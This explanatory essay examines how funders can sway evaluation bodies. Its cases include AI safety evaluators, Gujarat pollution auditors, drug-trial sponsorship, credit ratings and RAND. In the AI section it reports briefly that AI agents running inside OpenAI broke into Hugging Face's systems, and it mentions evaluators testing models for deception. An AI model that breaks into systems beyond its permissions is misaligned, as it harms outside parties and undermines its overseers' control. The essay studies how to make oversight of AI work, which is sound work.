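# Funding evaluation bodies so that they stay independent of their funders

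## What evaluation bodies do and how funders can influence them

An evaluation body tests or analyses a technology and reports to people who must make decisions about it. Armed services have used such bodies to judge weapons and tactics, and environmental regulators have used them to learn how car exhaust affects health. Governments and companies now use them to find out what artificial intelligence (AI) models can do and how they fail. The work requires money, data and access to the technology, and often the only parties who can supply these have a stake in the findings. Relying on their support makes it harder for a body to choose its own studies, report them freely and keep operating after a result that one of its funders dislikes.

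A client of an evaluation body is a party that relies on its findings, such as a regulator, an armed service, a government buyer or a company that deploys the technology being evaluated. A developer builds that technology. A funder is anyone who pays for the body's work, so a client or a developer can also be a funder. The work programme is the list of studies the body will do in a period, with the money and staff for each. Capture means that the body's choice of questions, methods or reports serves a funder's interest instead of the body's stated purpose. A captured body need not have taken a bribe or invented a number, and everything it publishes may be true.

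Suppose a health ministry pays half the budget of an institute that tests AI models, because the ministry must decide which models hospitals may use for advice on drug doses. Three companies that build such models pay the other half. The institute's staff give a model questions or scenarios and analyse its responses. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (NPR, 2026) describes this as the usual practice. Some tests measure capabilities, such as skill at hacking or biology, some check for bad behaviour such as lying, and others examine a company's safety procedures. A bad result can lead a developer to add safeguards or postpone a release. In this example, it can also lose a company a large contract and embarrass a minister who has already announced the rollout. The ministry and the companies therefore both have a stake in the results, and both may be hoping for good ones.

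### Three senses of independence

Anthropic, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), asked that evaluators hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic develops the Claude models, so this is a developer's view of the matter, and it concerns ties to one company. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, start from the evaluator's side and arrive at a wider test, with three conditions that they treat as separate and all necessary. Adapted slightly, they are these:

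- Independence of judgement: the body's staff choose questions and methods, interpret the results and report them without undue influence from developers or from whoever supplies the resources.
- Independence of operation: the staff can run their tests, and run them again, on computers, data and model access that no interested party can withdraw at will.
- Independence of finance: the body can carry on when a payer leaves. (Adan and colleagues speak here of institutional continuity, which takes in agreements and institutions as well as money.)

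A body can have some of these without the others. Masakhane, an African research community, designed the Uhura benchmark to test models in African languages. Its researchers controlled the design, but they used the OpenAI and Anthropic models through commercial interfaces, with free credits from OpenAI. They could not look inside the models, and no document shows that they could renew the credits. Sunbird AI in Uganda controlled its design, data and publication, and ran its tests on computing time paid for by a Hewlett Foundation grant. It had both judgement and operation, but it had secured nothing beyond the project.

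Kenya's AI Safety Institute has a permanent team and a mandate of several years. In a 2025 joint exercise among national institutes, it built new test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but according to the published record, other institutes ran the models and supplied the scoring tools. The European Union's AI Office did the reverse, running tests that others had designed. Across twelve African projects, Adan and colleagues found that control over design alone never brought more than partial independence. They concede that this result follows partly from their definitions, and twelve cases is a small sample. Still, the examples show that it is too coarse to ask simply whether an evaluation body is independent.

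### Where a funder can act

A study passes through six points at which a payer, or anyone else who supplies something the body needs, can shift the outcome.

The earliest point at which funders can influence an evaluation is the choice of questions. In April 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported, OpenAI said that it would stop assessing its models before release for the risk that they could persuade or manipulate people, and would handle that risk through terms of use and monitoring instead. Whatever its merits, that decision rules out unwelcome findings from those assessments. OpenAI was deciding about its own testing, but a funder or client can similarly limit what an outside body finds by paying for some studies and not others. If the ministry in the example pays for a study of dosing errors in adults but never for one in children, the institute's report will be accurate, but the hospitals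 will overestimate how much they know.

Funders can also influence an evaluation by choosing who does it. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, warn that evaluators have a reason to be lenient when companies can shop around. They cite credit rating before the 2008 financial crisis, when a bank that failed to get a top rating from one agency could go to another. In such a market, the evaluators who get hired are those that already use gentler methods or milder wording, so none has to change its judgment. A company may also control which individuals do the work. Mother Jones, in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), reported that under many of OpenAI's agreements with outside assessors, the company approves each member of the research team.

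Funders have room to influence an evaluation body's methods because AI testing has few settled ones. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that people have not worked out how to evaluate even the simplest form of AI effectively. Where several methods are defensible, a funder can favour one without breaking any rule. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, distinguishes assessments that confirm whether a developer carried out its own tests well from assessments that apply independent methods. If a company tested its model's dosing advice only on tidy textbook cases, a confirmatory assessment could truthfully report that the company ran the test properly, even though nobody had tried the model on hurried notes from a real ward.

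Control over the scoring tools also matters. In the 2025 joint exercise, the lead institutes built the automated scorers, which were least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this division of control caused the errors, but they point out that the people best placed to notice them had the least say over the tools.

A developer can also influence an evaluation through the access it grants, whether or not it pays for the work. In July 2026 AI agents running inside OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two nonprofits, Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR) and Redwood Research, went to OpenAI to investigate. In October 2026 Reuters reported, in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*, that the work was planned for two days but took six, over three visits. The researchers received a more complete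 set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had flagged gaps. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that the investigators also could not query the model involved, and that the volume of material forced them to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A company can cause gaps of this kind by being slow, cautious or merely disorganised. The investigators' report will then be accurate about what they saw, but it will omit the rest or cover it only tentatively.

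Publication terms differ in how much control they give the company being evaluated. A survey form for AI companies from the Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group, lists options that include evaluators publishing without prior approval and the company reviewing, and perhaps redacting, the findings before publishing them itself. Negotiations over such terms were still under way in the autumn of 2026. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators may publish, out of concern for trade secrets. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before control their own conclusions and decide what to publish, though it reserves approval over reports from new firms. OpenAI said that it did not seek approval over full texts and that it redacts confidential information.

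The same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of a risk. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reprints terms from OpenAI's agreement with Apollo Research, an evaluator that looks for deceptive behaviour in models. Apollo may not publish what it learns in conversation with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it separately. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This is a real protection, but readers still do not learn what was left out. Charnock and colleagues would give the developer only a narrow right to redact sensitive information. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction is material to the report's conclusions.

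The last stage is renewal, which determines whether the body gets another contract or invitation. The decision comes after the report, but evaluators can anticipate it, so it can affect every earlier stage. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes an implicit pressure on assessors to avoid findings that could jeopardise access to future models. METR and Redwood were unusually candid about a similar pressure. They told Reuters that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outside evaluators after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the Hugging Face report. They stood by their findings and said that, beyond OpenAI's redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. Even if their account is accurate, no outsider can compare the published report with the one they would have written without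 that worry.

Experiments on payment can measure how much such expectations change findings in general, though not in a single case. An evaluator can also have more at stake than its evaluation fee. Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture directly for evaluation work, and the two already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

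### Why refusing interested money is not enough

Taking no money from anyone with a stake would help with renewal and the choice of questions, but an evaluation body would still depend on others for information. Kalkar and colleagues separate upstream information, which the developer holds and which covers how it built and tested the model, from downstream information about what happens in use, such as operating logs and complaint records. The institute in the example needs both. Only the companies can tell it what they trained a model on, and only the hospitals know whether a pharmacist checks each dose before a nurse gives it. METR's case shows that raising more money does not remove this dependence either. METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, yet OpenAI still agreed to a narrower study of its models than METR had proposed.

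The law can give evaluators access to a model without the developer's consent. According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), draft European rules would entitle the European Commission to model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), hosting infrastructure and every level of access that a company's own employees have. That would greatly change the Commission's evaluations, but evaluators would not learn from this access which decisions a hospital or a ministry faces. Without clients involved in its work, an evaluation body can easily become very good at answering questions that no decision-maker has asked.

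Disinterested funders are also hard to find. A government that is the sole funder may also buy the technology or want the industry to grow. CNBC, in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), reported that President Trump was unwilling to impede an industry that drives the economy and the stock market. Brundage and colleagues observe that government evaluators also tend to specialise in risks that match national priorities. This is reasonable for a security agency, but it leaves other risks to other bodies. A foundation has no product to sell, but it has views about which dangers matter, and its grants end. All twelve of the African projects ran on time-limited resources. Companies, governments and foundations are not equally dangerous as funders, since a company with a release at stake has a more direct interest in a particular result than a foundation usually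 has. But a body with a single funder of any kind has no other source of money when that funder objects.

### Four decisions

The design task comes down to four decisions, which one party can hold together or several can divide:

1. Who pays, for how long, and whether a payer can leave after a bad result.
2. Who chooses the studies. Funders can choose them, the body can, or each party can fill a reserved share of the work programme that the others cannot veto.
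3. Who assigns the work, meaning which evaluator, and which people within it, examine which product.
4. Who controls access and publication, including who settles a dispute about a withheld log or a redacted page.

Kalkar and colleagues write that AI developers now largely control what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays, what becomes public and how people interpret it. Whoever pays doesn't have to control the other decisions. For example, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can appoint an outside expert to review a financial firm and make the firm pay for the review.

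Taking one decision away from funders may achieve little, however, if they keep others. Suppose the ministry and the three companies pay into a common fund, the institute's director picks the studies, and an administrator with no stake in the results assigns the testers. If the companies still decide which logs the testers see and which evidence they may publish, a company with a dangerous dosing model can keep its failures out of the report without changing the budget.

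## What studies show about payment and findings

Researchers can't tell from a lenient report alone whether its author feared losing a contract or sincerely judged the product safe. To find out, they need a second measurement of the same thing by someone the payer cannot reward. They seldom have one, but they have found or made comparisons of roughly this kind for factory pollution, psychiatric drugs and bonds.

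Payment can bias findings by tilting answers towards the payer's interest (result bias) or by tilting the choice of questions that way, even if every answer is correct (agenda bias). The evidence on result bias is much stronger, and the best of it comes from an experiment with environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

### Auditors who work for the plants they audit

Since 1996, Gujarat has required industrial plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly environmental audit to the state's Pollution Control Board. Each plant chooses and pays a private audit firm. The auditors visit for about a day in each of three seasons, measure pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and send their readings to the plant and the Board. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues studied this system with the Board in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting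 Firms* (2013).

The Gujarat High Court, which created the scheme, had tried to limit the conflict of interest. An audit firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a team could take on at most 15 plants a year. The Board recertified teams every two years and could strike off an auditor who filed inaccurate reports. Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors were probably not taking all the readings.

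The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in the audit years 2009 and 2010. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules, and the other 240 carried on as before. Four things changed for the treated plants:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool, which the researchers had raised for the study. The fee covered the average cost of the measurements and left a modest margin.
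- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, unannounced and usually within a couple of weeks, at the same places and with the same procedures. Duflo and colleagues call these repeat measurements back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000, and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

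Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of the untreated plants without warning the auditors. Under the usual arrangement, auditors had reported that 93% of untreated plants met the legal limit for particles in boiler smoke, with 73% of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% of readings fell in that range and 59% were above the limit.

The back-checks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. Favouritism can't explain this, because plants have no reason to pay for reports that make them look dirtier. Duflo and colleagues suggest that it was cheaper to write down a reading just within the limit than to take a sample and document a very low one. If so, the reports were inaccurate partly because auditors favoured their customers and partly because hardly any customers were paying for proper sampling and documentation.

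Across all the pollutants, about 29% of readings at untreated plants were false passes. The new rules cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but did not end false reporting. In the treated group, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit, compared with 14% of the back-checks.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked for treated and untreated plants at the same time, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each firm with itself to check whether the new rules had simply attracted more honest auditors. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show a pass at treated plants than at untreated ones. The same-firm comparison on the much smaller set of readings with a matching back-check points the same way, but is too imprecise to be strong evidence alone. These firms could report more truthfully when the incentives changed, even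 while they continued to report falsely at untreated plants. This counts against the view, which the researchers trace to work by Max Bazerman and others, that auditors with close ties to a client find impartiality psychologically impossible.

About six months after the last audit visit, treated plants also polluted less than untreated ones, by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely readings usually spread). Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate partly reflects a few extremely dirty untreated plants, and capping the highest readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the limit barely moved because the improvement came from the worst polluters, where the Board was most willing to act on accurate reports. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70%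 of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, and in fewer than 10% where the excess was slight.

### Which part of the package worked

All the treated plants got the whole package, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from each of random assignment, the central pool and back-checks. Duflo and colleagues explain that the sample was too small to test each part alone.

The second year is a partial exception. Just when pay for accuracy began, reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at treated plants but did not jump at untreated plants. This is decent evidence that the bonus affected reporting, assuming nothing else changed for the treated plants at that moment. There is also a weaker hint that back-checks improved accuracy. Auditors who had recently had a reading back-checked at an untreated plant, where they had no reason to expect it, then reported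 more accurately at untreated plants.

The case for the remaining parts rests on reasoning alone, though the reasoning is good. If auditors are paid from a pool but plants still choose them, lenient auditors will still win work. Random assignment at the old price would leave auditors unable to afford the measurements, and without back-checks they could keep a higher fee for themselves or return it to the plant as a kickback. The Gujarat experiment shows that a pool worked in combination with assignment, a realistic fee and a credible chance of getting caught, so it doesn't prove that a pooled fund alone makes evaluators honest.

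The experiment also lasted only two years, and the researchers say that back-checkers might eventually begin to collude with auditors. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of about $7,300, but they describe this estimate as tentative.

### Favourable results without false data

The auditors in Gujarat made up numbers. In medicine, where companies often pay for trials of their own products, most of the bias seems to arise without fabricated data.

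The broadest evidence comes from *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a Cochrane systematic review in which Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined evidence from 75 papers, each comparing many company-sponsored and other studies of drugs and medical devices. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 27% more often than other studies (plausible range 17% to 37%) and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often. Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence for the first finding as moderate quality and for the second as low. They could conclude almost nothing about harms, because only four papers had data and the plausible range extended from far fewer favourable results to nearly three times as many.

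The usual checks of method would not have revealed the problem. Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on these checks, such as whether the researchers had concealed who would get which treatment, and they did better at blinding (keeping people unaware of who got the drug). However, their conclusions agreed with their own results less often than in other studies, which means a summary can oversell results that the paper reports accurately.

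Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship leads to more favourable findings. This is a little stronger than their comparison allows, because companies may choose to pay for trials of drugs that really are better, or may test them against weak rivals. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same pair of drugs under different funders. The drug maker Wyeth introduced the antidepressant Effexor in 1993 and over the next decade and a half was the sole funder of 14 trials against Prozac, which belonged to Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, and in one of the three trials of the same two drugs that had other funding.

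Oostrom extended the comparison to 509 published randomised, double-blind trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics. She measured each drug's advantage over the placebo or, if there was none, over the weakest treatment in the trial. When the drug's maker was a sponsor, that advantage was larger by 49% of its average size. The effect was somewhat smaller but remained when she counted only trials from after the drug's approval, or stopped counting trials as sponsored solely because an author had declared a conflict of interest. For antipsychotics alone, she could not distinguish the effect from zero, but that group was small and its result was also compatible with the one for antidepressants.

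Oostrom found that selective publication explains most of the effect of sponsorship on reported results, while trial length, dose and the kind of patient explain little. Trials that favored the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published, and the effect shrank when she included unpublished trials. The published literature could therefore have misled doctors even if every trial in it was honest and competent. Putting a more independent scientist in charge of each trial would do little to fix this if the sponsor could still withhold the results.

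In 2005, a committee of medical journal editors made registration before the start of a trial a condition of publication. Oostrom found a smaller sponsorship effect after the rule, and a smaller one among registered trials than among unregistered ones. But other disclosure practices were changing in the same years, and only 12% of her sample was ever registered, so registration may explain less of the difference than these comparisons suggest. It does at least leave a record of a trial whose results are never published.

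The effect of sponsorship varies by field. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites work by Rao in which industry-funded nutrition studies reported only 3.2% more positive findings than others, with studies of grains accounting for most of the difference. Gujarat's 29 false passes in 100 and Oostrom's 49% are therefore not reliable estimates for other fields.

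### Ratings under two kinds of payer

Credit rating allows a more direct comparison of payers. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower pays for the grade under the issuer-pays model, and potential lenders pay under the investor-pays model. The borrower corresponds to the developer, and the potential lenders correspond to the evaluation body's client.

In one of two 2011 studies that Duflo and colleagues describe, Strobl and Xia compared the ratings that an issuer-paid agency and an investor-paid agency gave to the same companies. The gap between the ratings was wider where the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Different methods could explain a gap, but they would not obviously explain that pattern.

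Griffin and Tang studied one agency's ratings of collateralised debt obligations, the bundles of loans and bonds whose high ratings collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. A team close to the business side assigned the ratings, and a surveillance team monitored them afterwards. The surveillance team's judgements were more accurate, and the difference in accuracy predicted later downgrades. Sincere ignorance about a new product probably explains some of the inflated ratings before 2008, but it is hard to see how it explains all of them if colleagues in the same firm were making more accurate judgements.

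In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, reached an agreement that required the credit rating agencies to collect payment for their ratings upfront. This makes it harder for an issuer to pay only for a rating it likes, but the issuer still chooses which agency to approach. Having investors pay instead would not remove every interest in the outcome, since an investor who already holds a bond may also want it rated highly.

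### The studies that nobody does

All this evidence concerns the answers evaluators give, not the questions they choose to study. The Gujarat experiment could not have detected agenda bias, because regulation had fixed the audit's format and the list of pollutants. A plant could buy a false reading for sulphur dioxide, but it couldn't have the auditor study something else. If a dangerous chemical was missing from the list, both treated and untreated plants would have filed reports that omitted it but looked accurate, and the back-checkers, who measured the same pollutants, would have confirmed them.

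Fabbri, Lai and colleagues (2018), in *The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda*, define the research agenda as the initial step in research, when somebody settles the purpose of a study and frames its questions. They searched three databases for studies of industry's influence on that step, up to September 2017, and found 36. As Freudenberg (2018), in *Defining Appropriate Roles for Corporations in Public Health Research and Practice*, notes, these covered medical, food, biotechnology and tobacco companies among others. (The tobacco industry's own research bodies come up again in the next section but one.)

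In 19 of the 36 papers in a scoping review, industry tended to favour research questions about things that companies could sell, according to Research Career's *Research risked by corporate distortion*. Medical companies tended to fund work on drugs and devices. Food companies typically funded work on single nutrients, which a manufacturer can add to a product and advertise, rather than whole diets. A scoping review surveys a scattered literature without pooling the results into one estimate, so the count doesn't measure how far industry money changed any field's research agenda.

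*The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri and colleagues, in which 40% of food-industry projects looked at lack of physical activity as a health risk and 10% looked at highly processed food. The imbalance may partly reflect who paid for the research, but physical activity does affect health, and we can't tell how much the funding mattered without knowing what other funders chose to study.

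Sponsors can also frame a study's question so that their product is unlikely to do badly. The same source cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, with another drug from the same company or with a different dose of itself. Even if such a trial is flawless, doctors may still not know whether a competitor's drug works better. Oostrom also found that companies test their drugs against weaker competitors. Her 49% figure excludes this effect because she held the pair of drugs constant, so the full advantage that a sponsor gets from its money may well be larger.

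Checking publications against other records of a study can uncover hidden results. The James Lind Library, which documents the history of fair tests in medicine, describes how Chan and colleagues compared 274 trial protocols from the files of a Danish ethics committee with the resulting publications. What the trial investigators reported differed systematically from what they had planned, depending on statistical significance. The investigators denied suppressing data despite this evidence. Other researchers have made similar comparisons using the files of the US Food and Drug Administration.

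None of these methods works on a study that nobody proposed, because it has no protocol, no reading to repeat and no regulator's file. The reports that do exist may all be true. To notice the gap, someone has to list the questions that users need answered, without first asking what the funder would support, and compare the list with the work programme. In the previous section's example, the hospitals could not have learned that they needed a study of children's doses by re-testing the study of adult doses. Disclosing who paid warns readers about the studies they are reading but gives little clue to the missing ones. Fabbri and colleagues accordingly recommend more money for independent research in addition to disclosure.

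### What carries over to AI evaluation

The effect probably runs in the same direction in AI evaluation, since there is no apparent reason to think AI evaluators care less about winning their next contract than auditors in Ahmedabad do, but the remedies are harder to apply to AI.

A back-check requires a measurement that a second competent person should be able to reproduce. In Gujarat, auditors and back-checkers used the same technology to measure particles against a limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. AI evaluators have few settled methods, and two honest teams may get different results because they wrote different prompts or gave the model different tools. The system being tested can also change. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, and the typical back-check in Gujarat came ten days after the audit.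 A back-check of an AI evaluation would mean little unless the developer kept the tested version available and the evaluator kept a full record of the test.

Paying evaluators for accuracy is even riskier. Where methods are in dispute, it rewards them for agreeing with whoever checks their work, and an evaluator with a better method could lose money for using it. Back-checks of an evaluator's work could sensibly start with narrower matters, such as whether it ran the tests it described and scored them as it said.

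The number of clients also matters. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and a few dozen audit firms, so losing one plant would not ruin an auditor. Kalkar and colleagues describe independent AI evaluation as dependent on the goodwill of a small group of companies. With only a handful of developers, even a fair lottery would soon assign an evaluator to the same one again, and the evaluator may soften a report with that in mind. A yearly lottery would also waste the time evaluators spend learning a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues anticipated this problem in financial audits and suggested assignments of more than a year where an auditor must first learn a client's books.

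They also note that reputation can discipline auditors better in a concentrated market, though American experience suggests that reputation is not enough without regulation. Randomly assigning auditors did not lead more plants to file audits, even though the law required them to. In each of the two years, about 30% of the treated plants filed none, much as before.

Registration looks easier to adapt. An evaluation body could publish a list of planned tests before running any of them, leaving out sensitive details, and later account for each one. This requires no agreement on the best method. Brundage and colleagues point out that in today's assessments, outsiders can seldom tell from public information whether anyone softened or withheld a negative finding, and registration would help with this.

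It would not help with tests that never get onto the list, and AI has no equivalent of Gujarat's fixed set of pollutants. Kalkar and colleagues cite a 2023 finding by Weidinger and others that evaluations concentrated on the capabilities of text models and gave much less attention to how people interact with AI and to its effects on society. That gap may reflect what developers wanted to pay for, but it may equally reflect what is easy to test or what researchers find interesting, and the published evaluations are not enough to tell which.

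## How government operational research bodies were funded and who chose their studies

Armed forces have long worked with evaluators who depend on them for money and data. During the Second World War they recruited scientists to analyse weapons and tactics, and afterwards they had to decide who would employ these scientists and how much say they would have over what they studied. Historians have recorded some of the arguments that followed, including several about which questions deserved a study, an issue the Gujarat experiment could not test.

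The scientists practised operational research, the quantitative analysis of how forces and equipment perform, for people who must decide how to use or buy them. According to AUSA's *Operations Research and the United States Army* (2015), the British term first described the work of teams that helped Royal Air Force Fighter Command use newly invented radar.

*Intelligence for Force Design* (Asaf, 2016), by an Israeli colonel who once headed his air force's operations research branch, sets out the steps of a typical study. The analyst first works out what the decision-maker needs to know and which options are available. Generals choosing between plans for a war in Lebanon, for example, may want to know how much damage Israeli towns would suffer under each plan. The analyst then builds a model that combines estimates of Hezbollah's rocket fire, the army's success in suppressing it, the performance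 of air defences and the behaviour of civilians. Nobody knows these quantities in advance, so the analyst makes reasonable assumptions and checks how much the answer changes when the assumptions change.

The armed forces are the client for such a study, and only they can supply the plans and much of the data and act on the results. Asaf adds that decision-makers often see the work only once it is finished. The analysts may therefore have carefully compared the alternatives within a framework that no decision-maker has discussed with them.

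Office of Technology Assessment's *History of the Department of Defense Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (1995), written for the US Congress, covers the four American bodies that are most useful to compare:

| Body | Main client and payer | Who ran it |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | Air Force | Douglas Aircraft, 1946–48; the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit, since then |
| Operations Research Office | Army | Johns Hopkins University, 1948–61 |
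| Center for Naval Analyses and its forerunner | Navy | Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1945; Franklin Institute from 1962; later the University of Rochester; Hudson Institute from 1983; independent by 1995 |
| Institute for Defense Analyses | Office of the Secretary of Defense | A nonprofit founded in 1956 |

### RAND's two years inside an aircraft company

In October 1945 the Army Air Forces, which soon became the US Air Force, held a conference on how to keep some of their wartime scientists. The planners believed that civil service pay would not attract good people, that scientists would not want to work directly under officers, and that no university would want a highly classified project. They also thought the project needed an existing firm to get a good start. In March 1946 the Army Air Forces gave the Douglas Aircraft Company a $10 million contract for Project RAND,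 short for research and development. The commanding general, H. H. Arnold, was close to the company's president, Donald Douglas, and one of Arnold's sons had married Douglas's daughter.

Project RAND therefore began inside a developer, but Douglas did not control it alone. According to a talk RAND gave in the mid-1950s, an advisory council of aircraft company executives governed the project. RAND also passed some of its work to Boeing and Northrop. The government hoped the whole industry would take an interest, but according to the Office of Technology Assessment, Douglas's competitors were suspicious. Douglas also wanted to be rid of the project, because it believed the government was withholding contracts it would otherwise have won in order to look even-handed.

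In 1948 the project became the RAND Corporation, an independent nonprofit with its own trustees, about 300 staff and start-up money from the Ford Foundation. RAND's own talk gives a different reason for the move, that the organisation had grown enough to justify a permanent home, but both reasons can be true. Neither account contains an accusation that Project RAND slanted a study towards Douglas, so although we know that Douglas's ownership damaged trust, we don't know whether it affected the work.

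The Air Force had the same problem twice more. In 1957 it hired analysts who worked for Melpar, a company that sold test equipment to the Department of Defense. Melpar tried to keep them physically and organisationally separate from its other business, but other companies and the Air Force's own research command still objected. In 1958 RAND helped move the core of the group into a new nonprofit, Analytic Services (ANSER).

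In the other case, Ramo-Wooldridge had overseen the engineering of long-range missiles since 1954, with access to government plans and other contractors' proprietary data. Its contract included a clause barring it from hardware work, but it then merged with Thompson Products, which had no such clause, to form TRW. A congressional subcommittee recommended turning the missile oversight unit into a nonprofit, but TRW did not want to give it up. In 1960 the Air Force instead had a new nonprofit created, the Aerospace Corporation, which drew 75% of its staff from the TRW unit.

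Some of the complaints came from competitors, who had commercial reasons to make them. But the Air Force reached the same solution three times in twelve years, in Melpar's case after the company had tried an internal wall.

When the Air Force set up Aerospace, it also wrote into its contracts with the manufacturers that Aerospace could enter their facilities, speak to their personnel and see their information. Aerospace therefore did not have to negotiate access with each company it oversaw.

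### How RAND's studies were chosen

According to RAND's *Project AIR FORCE 1946-1996* (1996), one of RAND's founding principles was that it would choose the subjects and directions of its research "as much as possible". The qualification was needed from the start, because RAND's first report was a rush job for its client. General Curtis LeMay wanted a feasibility study of satellites within three weeks, knowing that the Navy had commissioned two contractors to report on the same subject. RAND delivered its report two days before the Navy's arrived.

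The contract was very broad. It covered research on intercontinental warfare, other than surface warfare, to recommend "preferred techniques and instrumentalities". This was core funding in the sense used here, because it paid for a whole programme and RAND could start a study without a new contract.

By the mid-1950s the arrangement was more elaborate. According to the RAND talk, a management committee of the director, the associate directors and the chiefs of the seven technical divisions kept the programme under constant review, so RAND's own people drew up the list of studies. The Air Force influenced the list through daily contact, requests and a Military Advisory Group of senior officers who met RAND twice a year.

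Shortly before the talk, the Air Force had asked the main agencies in its headquarters to submit long-range problems suitable for RAND. RAND had already begun or scheduled work on most of them, and took this as a sign that the two sides understood each other. But a body that had learned to anticipate its client's wishes would show the same overlap, and the comparison could not reveal questions that neither side had considered.

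RAND could also refuse work, though its refusals did not always last. When the Air Force asked it to work on logistics, RAND replied that it had almost no competence in the field and recommended that someone else do it. The Air Force persisted, and RAND set up a logistics programme. Within about a year, another Air Force command wanted the work to expand into maintenance faster than RAND had planned. In 1957, the Air Force asked RAND to take over the Melpar office, and RAND refused because it considered the job a staff function outside its mission. That refusal led to the creation of ANSER.

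The Air Force could also take its work elsewhere. In 1948 it decided that the kind of air-defence research RAND was willing and able to do would not meet its requirements and schedules, so it went to MIT. A new laboratory there took on the experimental work, and RAND carried on with its own analysis. The disagreement did little harm to either side because the Air Force could get what it needed without changing RAND's programme.

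RAND's results reached many people besides the officers who had asked for them. Formal recommendations went to the Air Staff, while major technical reports circulated across the Air Force, the Department of Defense and other agencies, and among contractors with a need to know. The Air Force also encouraged RAND to publish unclassified work, and its staff produced about a hundred unclassified papers a year. This wide circulation would have made it harder for an office to suppress a report it disliked, though the office could still ignore it.

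Project RAND took the name Project AIR FORCE in 1976. Today RAND describes it as the Department of the Air Force's only federally funded centre devoted entirely to studies and analyses. It has four programmes, covering strategy and doctrine, force modernisation, resource management, and the workforce and its health. RAND's public description does not explain how RAND and the Air Force now agree on individual studies. Under the federal rules for such centres, at least as they stood in 1995, the sponsor formally makes that decision.

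### What happened when RAND's findings were unwelcome

In 1951 the Air Force asked RAND to help choose sites for new overseas bomber bases. The early jet bombers had short ranges, so many had to be based near the Soviet Union, where a surprise attack could destroy them. Air Force planners assumed they would get enough warning to launch first, so they expected RAND to arrange the bases for the most effective strike.

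The RAND team instead asked which arrangement would leave enough bombers intact after a Soviet attack to strike back. It recommended moving bombers further away or home to the United States, relying more on long-range aircraft and aerial refuelling, and protecting critical base facilities. Carl Builder, a RAND analyst, writes in RAND's anniversary volume that many in the Air Force disliked the proposal and that the researchers made few friends by pressing it so hard. The argument still helped shift American nuclear policy towards surviving an attack and retaliating.

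This is the best example in these histories of an evaluator correcting the question as well as answering it. A study that kept to the original request could have been faultless and still have recommended bases that the Soviets could easily destroy. The broad contract helped by letting the team go beyond that request.

Other ideas fared worse. When RAND researchers proposed pilotless aircraft in the 1970s, they called them "remotely piloted vehicles" to make the idea easier for pilots to accept, but the name did not help much. In the 1980s the command responsible for long-range nuclear bombing repeatedly rejected the idea that precise conventional weapons could replace nuclear ones against many targets, though a former head of the command later admitted he had been wrong. RAND researchers also spent years promoting large floating bases, but the services never supported the idea enough for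 it to be thoroughly evaluated. The contract survived all of these disagreements, but the analysts often had little influence during them.

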